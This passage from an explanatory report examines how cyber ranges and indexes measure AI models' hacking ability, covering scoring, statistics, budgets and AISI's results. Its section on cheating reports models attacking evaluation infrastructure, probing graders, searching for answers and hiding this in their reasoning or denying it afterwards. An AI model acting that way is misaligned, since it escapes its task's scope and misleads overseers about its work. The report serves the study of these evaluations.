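| 6 | GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | Control of the domain | 37 |
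| 7 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 50 | Credential access | 36 |
| 15 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | Initial access | 13 |

Four models in the table took control of the domain, yet Booz Allen concluded that only Mythos could complete an intrusion. Sanabria (2026) found this confusing and, in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, inferred from a chart that a model apparently had to reach the objective reliably to get full marks. Mythos took control in every attempt with the stolen credential and also succeeded without one.

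The scores are harder to explain. Opus 4.8 has a higher intrusion score than GLM-5.2 even though it stopped three stages earlier. That could happen if GLM-5.2 got all the way once and did badly on its other attempts, but the report doesn't say how many points each stage was worth or how many attempts each model made. Booz Allen also writes that models of all kinds scored close to the maximum on the planted flaw, which seems to conflict with the vulnerability scores of zero it gave to eight of the 18 models.

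A further experiment undermined the ranking. Booz Allen connected Claude Sonnet to an attack harness, software that gives a model tools, memory and feedback on its actions. The combination rivalled Mythos. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) identifies Sonnet as the model that had ranked 15th. Incalmo made a similar difference to Sonnet 4 on MHBench.

Booz Allen published no index score for Sonnet with the harness and did not know how far Chinese or open-weight models would get with a harness suited to them, so there is no second ranking to compare with the original. Some of Sonnet's improvement may also reflect greater willingness to attack, since Booz Allen found that a model may refuse in one setting and comply when it has specialised tools or different instructions. A low score in the plain test could therefore mean that the model was unable to go further or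 declined to.

The ranking soon changed. Booz Allen reissued the report with an addendum on newer models, and according to Sanabria, GPT-6 Astra joined Mythos in getting full marks less than a week after the first release. By 28 October, Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) covered 30 models, with Claude Opus 5 in first place and three models at the "autonomous frontier". Opus 5 gained full control in every attempt, with and without the stolen credential, but the highest intrusion score was still 86, so the score must depend on something besides reaching the objective.

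Two models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8, refused to attack because Booz Allen lacked special access from their developers. Booz Allen marks such models with an asterisk. The highest intrusion score for a Chinese model rose from 47 to 70 with GLM-5.3-Flash, which anyone can run on their own computers without a provider monitoring its use.

Sanabria liked the test's simplicity and thought a Windows network was a reasonable choice, because most companies that get hacked use one. But he criticised Booz Allen for leaving out the costs, arguing that even a five-figure bill might deter attackers. Judging by the Zero Energy figures, model use may cost far less than that, though those figures come from another network and don't include the cost of setting up an attack.

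He also assumed that no security controls or defenders had tried to stop the models. Booz Allen calls the network "defended" and used intrusion-detection sensors to verify the scores, but doesn't say whether anything could block an attack or remove an intruder. So we can't tell from a score of 86 how the same model would do against a company that was monitoring its network.

### Conflicts of interest

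Booz Allen sells protection against the threat it measures. In the press release announcing the index, Booz Allen (2026) also launched Vellox Labs Guile, a product for defending against autonomous AI attackers. *The Offensive Frontier* recommends defences of this kind and claims that they reduced attackers' success by more than 95 per cent in the firm's own tests. It doesn't give the number of attempts or the starting success rate. It also asks the US government for binding deadlines, regular exercises and a national testing programme, all of which could bring the firm work.

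The results may still be right. AISI had already found that Mythos could take over a complete network, and Booz Allen drew attention to the harness experiment even though it weakened the firm's own ranking. But Booz Allen is the only source for the claim about defences, which is also the claim most closely tied to a product.

SpecterOps helped to build Zero Energy and has commercial ties to OpenAI, whose models have attacked the range. It joined OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme in June 2026 and signed a statement organised by OpenAI in August (Frank, 2026, *Why SpecterOps Signed OpenAI's Call for Collective Cyber Defense*). On 5 November, SpecterOps (2026) announced that it had become an OpenAI partner and would use the company's cyber models in work for clients. AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy five days later.

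SpecterOps calls its ranges "neutral", but a company that sells services based on a model benefits when the model looks capable. There is no sign that this incentive influenced Zero Energy. AISI ran the tests, the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, and GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, failed every attempt. Results for other developers' models would be a better check, but AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI models.

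Evaluators who work directly for developers may lose future work if they report an unwelcome result. Government institutes don't depend on developers' fees, but they need developers' cooperation to test a model before release.

### The case for specialists

The best argument for using specialist suppliers is that few other people can do the work. Building a good range requires someone who has attacked real company networks, someone who can run dozens of virtual machines reliably and someone who understands how AI agents fail. An institute that needs one new range a year would struggle to keep such a team busy. A supplier can spread the team's salaries across many customers, and its staff see current attacks in their other work.

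Specialist companies can also keep a range private more easily than a university, which usually has to publish its methods in detail. A company can publish its scoring method without releasing the network. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, for example, describes a method for scoring complete attacks, which outsiders can criticise without seeing the scenarios.

A scenario is harder to keep secret when several customers buy it. SpecterOps markets its ranges to AI companies as well as governments. If a developer used a ready-made scenario to prepare a model and a government later used the same scenario as a test, the model might already have learned the route. A custom range avoids this if the contract bars the supplier from reselling it, but the buyer then pays the full cost of building it.

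With only a few suppliers, one company's mistake can also affect several customers. When Irregular paused tests after a model reached a real website, anyone who needed those tests had to wait or find another evaluator. Different suppliers may also copy the same design habits, such as always hiding the decisive password in a document. Models could then do well on several seemingly independent ranges by learning one habit.

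Evaluators can limit these risks without building everything themselves. They can hire one company to build the range and another to attack it before the test, keep their own copy of the logs, and score the results in-house. On the assumptions in the Zero Energy budget, hiring two outside testers for two weeks would add about $15,000, or 6 per cent of the total.

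## How is a partial intrusion scored?

Many attempts on a hard range get only part of the way to the goal, so the evaluator has to decide how much credit to give them. There are five main measures. Full compromise records only whether the agent reached the final objective. Milestones reached is the number of intermediate steps it completed. Weighted milestones gives some steps more points than others, for example because they do more damage. Furthest stage records the latest stage of an intrusion that the agent reached, such as one of the seven in Booz Allen's index. Estimated human hours adds up the time a skilled person would need for the steps the agent completed.

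Suppose an agent attacks the four-host firm, logs in to the file server, and runs out of budget before it reads the handover note. The weights and times here are invented:

| Milestone | Weight | Human time | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands on the web server | 10 | 2 h | Yes |
| Administrator's rights there | 5 | 1 h | Yes |
| Credential for the file server | 5 | 30 min | Yes |
| Access to the firm's documents | 30 | 30 min | Yes |
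| Account with rights over the domain controller | 10 | 5 h 30 min | No |
| Control of the domain | 40 | 30 min | No |

The agent scores zero for full compromise, 67 per cent for milestones, 50 per cent for weighted milestones and 40 per cent for human hours. The furthest stage it reaches is lateral movement. The human-hours score is low because a person would spend most of the ten hours searching through documents, which the agent has barely started.

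Human hours are easy to understand but hard to measure. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that experts' actual times were available for just over a third of the tasks in the institute's suite of narrow cyber tests, and the other times are estimates. Experts also work at different speeds, and AI models struggle with some things that people do quickly. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a person about 20 hours. Crediting an agent that completes 22 of its 32 steps with about 14 hours of human work assumes that all the steps take equally long.

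### Detecting milestones

The builder can hide a different string at each milestone and have the agent submit the ones it finds. This is as easy to grade as a puzzle, but an agent may pass a milestone without noticing the string. A program can instead look for evidence on the range, such as a new login in the domain controller's records. *RangeFactory* checks attacks against hidden objectives, which makes it harder for an agent to pass the check without carrying out the attack.

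Transcripts show what happened between milestones. Ghanem recommends automatic graders that review the agent's progress and summarise where it got stuck, especially for hundreds or thousands of runs. A language model can do this by comparing each transcript with a list of milestones. It can recognise an unusual way of completing a step, but it may also give credit when an agent wrongly reports success. The evaluator therefore needs to test the grader on transcripts that people have marked. AISI has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

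It also helps to record how many tokens the agent had used when it reached each milestone. AISI plots the average number of steps completed against tokens used, so readers can see whether a model was still making progress when its token budget ran out.

### Routes nobody planned

Suppose another agent finds a previously unknown flaw in the four-host firm's file server that lets it break in from the web server without administrator's rights or the stored credential. It reads the handover note and takes over the domain. It has reached four of the six milestones, the same number as the agent that failed.

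An evaluator can give full marks to any agent that reaches the objective, whatever it skipped, but this doesn't help score an agent that takes a new route and stops halfway. It is better to define milestones by what the attacker has gained, such as access to the firm's documents, than by how it got there. The evaluator can then use a diagram such as Irregular's attack trees to work out which milestones the new route made unnecessary.

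Zero Energy had no planted route from which to define milestones. AISI gave the agents a single objective and observed how they pursued it. The agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools. A count of steps would not have recorded this behaviour, which, according to Zorz, AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. An evaluator could define milestones afterwards from the successful attempts, but a later agent that found a different route would score badly.

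### A range with 32 steps

Suppose an agent has to complete 32 steps in order and stops at its first failure. If it has the same independent chance *p* of completing each step, its chance of full compromise is *p*³². The average number of steps it completes is *p* + *p*² + … + *p*³², which equals *p*(1 − *p*³²)/(1 − *p*).

| Chance per step | Full compromise | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
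| 90% | 3.4% | 9 |
| 96.3% | 30% | 18 |
| 98.4% | 60% | 25 |

A small improvement on each step greatly increases the completion rate. An agent whose success rate per step rises from 90 to 96.3 per cent becomes almost nine times as likely to take over the network, and someone who looked only at full compromises might think it had suddenly gained a new ability.

AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of its first 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all 10, four more than the calculation predicts for a 30 per cent completion rate. The three complete attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18, compared with 12 in the calculation.

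A gap of four steps could easily be chance, because the average over ten attempts has a standard error of nearly four steps. Claude Opus 4.6's results are another hint that the calculation is too simple. It averaged 16 steps but never finished. If its steps had been equal and independent, that average would imply a completion rate of about 22 per cent and only a 9 per cent chance of no completions in ten attempts.

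A range with one difficult step would fit the Mythos results better. Suppose the agent always completes every step it reaches except the nineteenth, which it completes 30 per cent of the time. It would then finish the range in 30 per cent of attempts and average 0.3 × 32 + 0.7 × 18 steps, or about 22. Many other patterns would fit just as well, so we can't tell from the completion rate and the average which steps are difficult.

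The steps are also likely to require unequal effort, since reading a settings file takes one command, while finding the right document among thousands may take hours. A chart in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026) divides The Last Ones into nine larger milestones, ending with full network takeover. An agent may complete several small steps within one milestone and then make no progress towards the next.

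Steps also affect one another. One stolen credential may open three hosts, and an agent that keeps poor notes early on may fail at several later steps. Irregular finds that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or recover from their own errors. Agents can retry a failed step, but this leaves them fewer tokens for later ones. Evaluators therefore can't predict how often an agent will complete the whole intrusion by testing each step separately and multiplying the success rates.

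### Milestones or full compromise?

Until Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, every model scored zero for full compromise on that range, but some completed many more steps than others. Milestones also show where agents get stuck. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not complete Cooling Tower, a range with industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

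In one of the ranges that Liu and colleagues built, GPT-5.5 moved through separate networks but failed to obtain the credentials it needed to complete the final path. Scoring the attempt as zero would have hidden how far it got and what stopped it. Hints can help locate such problems. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 more concrete hints across their ranges, its score rose from 31.7 to 46.3 per cent, which suggests that finding the right approach was part of the difficulty.

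The main objection to milestones is that they can reward activity that leads nowhere. An agent that takes over ten unimportant PCs may outscore one that is a single step from the domain controller. The builder could award no points for the PCs, but then an agent that finds an unplanned route through one of them gets no credit for it. An average can also hide very different outcomes. Ten attempts that all stop at step 22 have the same average as the Mythos attempts, but none of the ten takes over the network.

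Full compromise is closer to what matters to a victim, but what counts as full compromise depends on the objective the builder chose. The agent that stopped at the file server never controlled the firm's domain, but it could have stolen every document. If the threat is data theft, copying the documents should be the final objective rather than a milestone worth 30 points.

Full compromise also stops being useful as a measure when every attempt succeeds. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both completed Zero Energy every time, so only measures such as time and cost could distinguish them. Evaluators should report the completion rate as the main result and the milestones beside it. A single combined score would not show whether a model often takes over the network or just gets close.

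### What a few attempts can show

The margin of error used so far in these examples, twice the standard error, breaks down when an agent succeeds every time or never. The standard error is then zero, which would mean that ten failures prove the agent can never succeed. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For a success rate *r* in *n* attempts, its limits are:

(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

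For a 95 per cent interval, *z* is 1.96. If evaluators repeated the whole test many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals they calculated would contain the agent's true success rate.

| Result | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 to 28% |
| 2 of 10 | 6 to 51% |
| 3 of 10 | 11 to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 31 to 83% |
| 12 of 12 (exact method) | 74 to 100% |

Wilson's formula is an approximation, but the exact calculation is simple for a perfect score. The exact lower limit for 12 completions in 12 attempts is about 74 per cent, because an agent with that true rate would complete all 12 about 2.5 per cent of the time, and a two-sided 95 per cent interval allows a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each end. The 78 per cent mentioned earlier was higher because it allowed a 5 per cent chance of error at one end.

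The intervals for 2 and 3 successes in ten attempts overlap almost completely, so those results can't show which of two models is better. AISI first reported 2 completions of The Last Ones for GPT-5.5 and later 3, and a ranking that one attempt can change isn't very reliable. If the true success rates were 20 and 30 per cent, an evaluator would need about 290 attempts with each model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

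Small samples can still reveal a large difference. GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy in 12 of 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, the chance of all three failures being Sol's by luck would be 1 in 455. This only shows that Astra is better on Zero Energy under the test's conditions, because the calculation doesn't account for how much another network might differ.

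An incomplete reset would undermine these calculations, because an agent could get credit for milestones it never reached itself. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by using the progress another model had left on a target.

### When agents cheat

An agent that finds an unplanned route through the range's own computers has still carried out an intrusion. But if it gets the answer by attacking the evaluator's software, the result is weak evidence of whether it could break into a company. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. It defines cheating as achieving a goal through a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. The label doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

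The published rates come from AISI's cyber tests, in which models had to find hidden flags. A monitor based on a language model read each run, including the model's reasoning where available, and marked individual actions as well as whole runs. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and used examples of cheating that people had found to estimate how many it missed. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026) gives the share of runs in which the monitor detected an attempt:

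| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. The GPT-5.4 rate is based on 67 of 475 runs, which gives a Wilson interval of about 11 to 18 per cent. The differences between the three OpenAI models could therefore be due to chance. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and thinks the details of the model's training matter more.

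Some models searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked systems that were not the target, including the one they were running on, or probed the testing software for the answer. In one test, which AISI had accidentally made impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure.

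When asked what they had done, the models did not always acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not reveal the cheating either. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87 per cent of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40 per cent of cases.

These percentages count all attempts to cheat, including failed ones that don't raise a score, so reducing the models' scores by them would have been wrong. Instead, AISI staff read transcripts to check that cheating hadn't inflated the published results. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in those results, but it can't rule out undetected cheating.

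AISI doesn't say whether it counts a run in which the agent succeeded by cheating as a failure or leaves it out. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 runs and reviewers find that it cheated in 10 of the 40. Its success rate is 30 per cent if the evaluator counts those 10 runs as failures and 33 per cent if it excludes them. Counting them as failures may understate the agent's ability, because it might have succeeded without cheating, so it is better to close the shortcut and run those attempts again. This is slow on a large range, where one attempt can last for days.

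### Why a score needs its budget

An agent that fails may have needed more time. UK AISI explains that limits on an agent's steps, tokens, time or spending keep tests affordable and comparable. Until recently, a larger budget rarely changed the result, because many models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from failures.

Newer models can make better use of a large token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded no completions. In AISI's narrower cyber tests, about 8 per cent of tasks needed a budget of at least 10 million tokens for any model to solve them.

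A low token limit affects long tasks most. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. If every task has the same limit, an agent may have enough tokens for a puzzle but run out on a range.

Token budgets also affect estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI measures the length of task, in human time, that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. For one recent model, that length rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. Across models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper with the larger budget. AISI still limits models to the smaller budget for some comparisons, because otherwise the best models solve so many of the narrow tasks that AISI can't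 calculate the measure.

The score also depends on how the token budget is divided. An evaluator with 100 million tokens could allow one long attempt or ten attempts of 10 million each. Ten short attempts give the agent more chances to get lucky, but none would have been long enough for the models AISI tested on The Last Ones. If a report gives only the total, readers can't tell how it was divided.

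A time limit can change how two models compare even when tokens are unlimited. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6. With a 24-hour limit, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would have succeeded, but more than half of GPT-6 Astra's would have failed. The evaluator would have reported a large difference in success rates even though both models solved the range every time they had enough time.

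## What have government institutes found?

AISI has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023, first by questioning chatbots, then with puzzles and finally with ranges. Its results on three ranges (The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy) run from April to December 2026. In those eight months, the best models went from sometimes taking over a weakly defended network to taking over a hardened one in every completed attempt.

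### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is a corporate range with 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to get through it. No model had finished it before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose results AISI published in April. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, so AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

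The comparison with older models is less even because AISI gave Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex only five attempts each with the full token budget, and stopped GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.7 at 10 million tokens. According to The Decoder, GPT-4o's progress levelled off early, so the lower limit probably made little difference to it.

Around the end of April, AISI published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete The Last Ones. gentic.news reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and solved 71.4 per cent of AISI's expert-level puzzles, compared with 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. Earlier in the month AISI had put Mythos Preview at 73 per cent, a bigger difference than the gap between the two models, so these scores can't show which model was better. But a second developer had reached roughly the same level within weeks. gentic.news also reports a warning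 from AISI that hacking ability was emerging from general improvements in AI. If that is right, a developer could produce a model that is good at hacking without intending to.

Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Neither GPT-5.5 nor the first version of Mythos Preview could complete it. On 13 May, AISI announced that a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, as quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). No model had done so before. The same version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts.

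Cooling Tower has less than a quarter as many steps as The Last Ones, yet models took longer to solve it and succeeded less often. The number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty because it depends on how finely the builder divides up an attack. The agent also has to get through an ordinary office network before it reaches the industrial equipment, and the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office network.

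AISI's narrower tests showed the same acceleration in the length of task that models could complete 80 per cent of the time. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 revised the estimate to 4.7 months. The length would grow slightly less than threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. METR found a similar doubling time, about 4.2 months, for software engineering.

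Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the faster trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a steeper trend, partly because the two models solved almost all of its longest narrow tasks, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI could set longer tasks on ranges, but it had already warned in April that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing the best models from one another.

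### Open-weight models and Kimi K3

The models that led these tests were all closed-weight, meaning that the developer keeps the model on its own servers and controls who uses it. In July 2026, AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public analysis of the gap between open-weight models and the leading models. AISI estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

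The upper figure comes from The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI had then tested, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, had got about as far. On AISI's narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 was only four months behind. On the range, it may have lacked the skill for a particular step or been unable to keep a long plan going, and AISI can't tell which from the step counts. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

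Open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a range attempt that used all 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of the 71 would succeed about half the time. But more attempts won't help if the model always fails at the same step, and V4-Pro didn't get as far on The Last Ones as Sonnet 4.5, which was behind the best models of its time.

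Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, did better. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested it together and published the results on 23 July, a week after the model's release. CAISI reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, and the leading US models averaged 28.5. Four closed-weight models had completed the range by then, the best two in 6 and 7 of their 10 attempts.

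| Model | Results published (2026) | The Last Ones completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | About the end of April | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | July | None | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Leading US models | July | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two | 28.5 |

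Kimi K3 completed roughly 170 steps across ten attempts. Its one success accounted for 32 of them, so its nine failures averaged about 15. Its overall average was close to that of Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier. This agrees with AISI's estimate of the gap, but ten attempts are too few to measure a gap in months precisely.

The two institutes also ran Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks all concern V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

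A model that failed in all 41 attempts to exploit V8 could still take over The Last Ones, so the range evidently doesn't require exploit-writing of that standard. V8 is an unusually difficult target, and the builders of The Last Ones deliberately included a route through the range. A model can succeed there mainly by finding and linking ordinary weaknesses.

The institutes switched off the system-level safeguards on the US closed-weight models, whereas Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Kimi K3's one success in ten is therefore closer than the US models' results to what an ordinary user could have got. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights, so other people can run it on their own machines. AISI points out that developers can't withdraw released weights or monitor how people use them.

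The assessment was preliminary. Because of the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the institutes could run only some of their usual tests, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. The Last Ones range has no active defenders, among other limits, so they concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. A single success is enough to support that conclusion, but it is little evidence of how reliably Kimi K3 could attack such networks.

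### Zero Energy

After April, AISI moved to harder ranges, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency. The hardest it has described publicly, Zero Energy, imitates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has three Active Directory forests, so an intruder who controls one doesn't automatically control the others.

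AISI gave the range common protections and tried to design it as a careful company would. Its staff worked out which threats the network would face, and experts, including some from the NCSC, reviewed the design for security. AISI wanted to find out whether a model could discover and exploit a route through such a network when nobody had planted one, according to its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

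AISI ran three OpenAI models on the range and published the results on 1 December 2026:

| Model | Attempts completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that ran to the end | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, each roughly a third of the median. The newer of the two Astra models needed about 64 per cent less time and 61 per cent less money than the older one. This improvement is easier to rely on because it doesn't depend on one lucky run.

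Thesis9 reports that AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't quantify the difference. AISI hasn't published a score for Mythos Preview on Zero Energy, so nobody can calculate how much better the Astra models are than the best model of April. The clearest comparison is with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July and which never solved Zero Energy.

AISI describes the two Astra models' work as "original and experimental security research". A model that could only repeat attacks from its training data would have been much less likely to succeed, because Zero Energy had no known solution for it to memorise.

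### What helped the models on Zero Energy?

Zorz lists several conditions that AISI disclosed with the results. Thesis9 adds the lack of internet access and the network's small size. Most of these conditions made the models' task easier than the same attack on a company would have been:

| Condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| No people or AI systems responding to the attack | Helped the models |
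| One Windows protection disabled | Helped |
| Older patches | Helped |
| Router fault that gave extra internal access | Helped |
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off | Helped, compared with the public versions |
| No cloud services or users | Unclear |
| Smaller than most corporate networks | Unclear |
| No internet access | Hindered |

The lack of responders is probably the most important limitation. In April, AISI said it wanted future ranges to have active monitoring, real-time incident response, and software that watches each computer for signs of attack. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody to investigate an alert or disconnect a compromised host. The test therefore can't show whether the models could have avoided detection or kept their access once somebody noticed them.

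The times suggest that responders who permanently removed the intruder within five hours would have stopped every run, while responders who needed a full day would have been too late for at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs. This assumes that the models would have worked at the same pace with defenders present. A model trying to stay hidden might work more slowly, which would give defenders more time but less to notice.

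The older patches and disabled protection affect how much the absence of a planted route matters. If a model got in through a flaw that a more recent patch would have fixed, that flaw would have worked much like a planted one, even though nobody put it there as a test. A company with up-to-date software wouldn't have had it. AISI could check for this by running the models again with all patches installed and the protection switched on. But many real companies are slow to install patches, so a success that relied on a missing patch would still be relevant to them.

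Because of the router fault, AISI says, the models in effect started from assumed compromise, as if they already had a foothold in the network. Their perfect record therefore shows how well they can move through the network and take control of it, but it is much weaker evidence that they could have broken in from outside.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures make it unlikely that the Astra models succeeded only because of mistakes in the set-up, since AISI doesn't say that Sol lacked the advantage those mistakes gave. The mistakes may still have made the Astra models faster or more reliable.

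AISI switched off the safeguards to measure what the models could do rather than how often they would refuse. Users of the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra would have faced those safeguards, so the result applies more directly to people with fewer restrictions, such as a thief who had copied the model or the vetted security professionals who get a more permissive version from OpenAI.

The remaining conditions could make the task easier or harder. AISI notes that a smaller network without cloud services gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through. The lack of internet access made the task harder. The test took place after AISI had tightened its rules in response to the July incident.

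### A floor or a ceiling?

AISI argues that readers should treat the results as a lower bound, because the models can probably do more than the test showed. Its earlier results support this. Mythos Preview was still advancing on The Last Ones when it ran out of tokens, and a newer version of Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower about a month after the first version had failed.

But the result is a lower bound only on what the models can do under similar conditions. A company with a security team might stop most of their attacks, so the 12 successes in 12 attempts don't set a minimum success rate against real companies. They also don't set one for Zero Energy as AISI intended it, without the router fault. GPT-6.2 Astra might still succeed every time on a corrected version, but AISI would have to test it on one to find out.

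Thesis9 reports that AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and sees no evidence that progress is slowing. For example, two models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's response

The NCSC treated the results as a reason for organisations to act. Peter Haigh argues in the agency's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI's progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Zorz reports that the agency urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, and Constantin reports that it wants them to reassess their resilience now.

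This goes further than the advice AISI gave in April. After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI recommended basic security measures: regular updates, strict control over who can access what, secure configuration and thorough logging. It also pointed organisations to Cyber Essentials, an NCSC scheme for protecting against common online threats. That advice fitted the evidence, because The Last Ones was a weakly defended network and better basic security would have made it harder to attack.

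The Astra models took over Zero Energy even though it followed many standard defensive practices. However, it had older patches, one Windows protection was disabled, and nobody was acting on its alerts. The result is therefore better evidence that an organisation can't rely on good design alone than that the usual measures fail when an organisation applies all of them.

The lag between closed and open-weight models adds to the urgency. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind, as AISI estimated, one of similar ability could become available to download between mid-March and mid-June 2027, and no developer could enforce safeguards on it. AISI warned in July that its estimate might not hold for the most recent jumps in ability, because it was based on open-weight models that matched the best closed models from before Mythos Preview.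 Nobody knew whether open-weight developers could repeat the larger jumps that followed.

No institute has published a test in which these models beat a live security team. The NCSC's request doesn't depend on such a test, because reviewing a risk assessment takes little effort. New monitoring or staff can take months to put in place, so an organisation that waited for results from a defended range might have too little time left to respond to them.

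The NCSC advised AISI on the harder ranges and reviewed Zero Energy's design. Its involvement makes it more likely that the network resembled ones its experts see in practice, but it also means that AISI's findings and the NCSC's response aren't two independent opinions about how hard the range was.

### How much depends on one institute?

All the range results here come from ranges that AISI commissioned or built. A second government institute, CAISI, also reported a result on The Last Ones in its assessment of Kimi K3, but that assessment used AISI's range and did not include one of CAISI's own. Any unintended shortcut in The Last Ones would therefore have affected the joint results as well. The Cooling Tower and Zero Energy results come from AISI alone.

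Mythos and GPT-6 Astra also did well on Booz Allen's Windows network, which is unrelated to AISI's ranges, so the conclusions about them have some support from outside government. But Booz Allen didn't report that its network lacked a planted route, and Zero Energy was built mainly to provide a network without one. The claim that a model can find its own route through a professionally reviewed network is therefore based mostly on 23 successful attempts on one range by two closely related models.

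Institutes in other countries have worked with AISI on testing methods. AISI lists a joint international exercise on testing agents in July 2025, whose subjects included cybersecurity threats. In May 2026 it signed an agreement with the Australian AI Safety Institute to share research findings and work on best practice. An international network of institutes met in Seoul that summer to discuss measurement. AISI's summaries of this work cover how to run tests and don't include scores from ranges.

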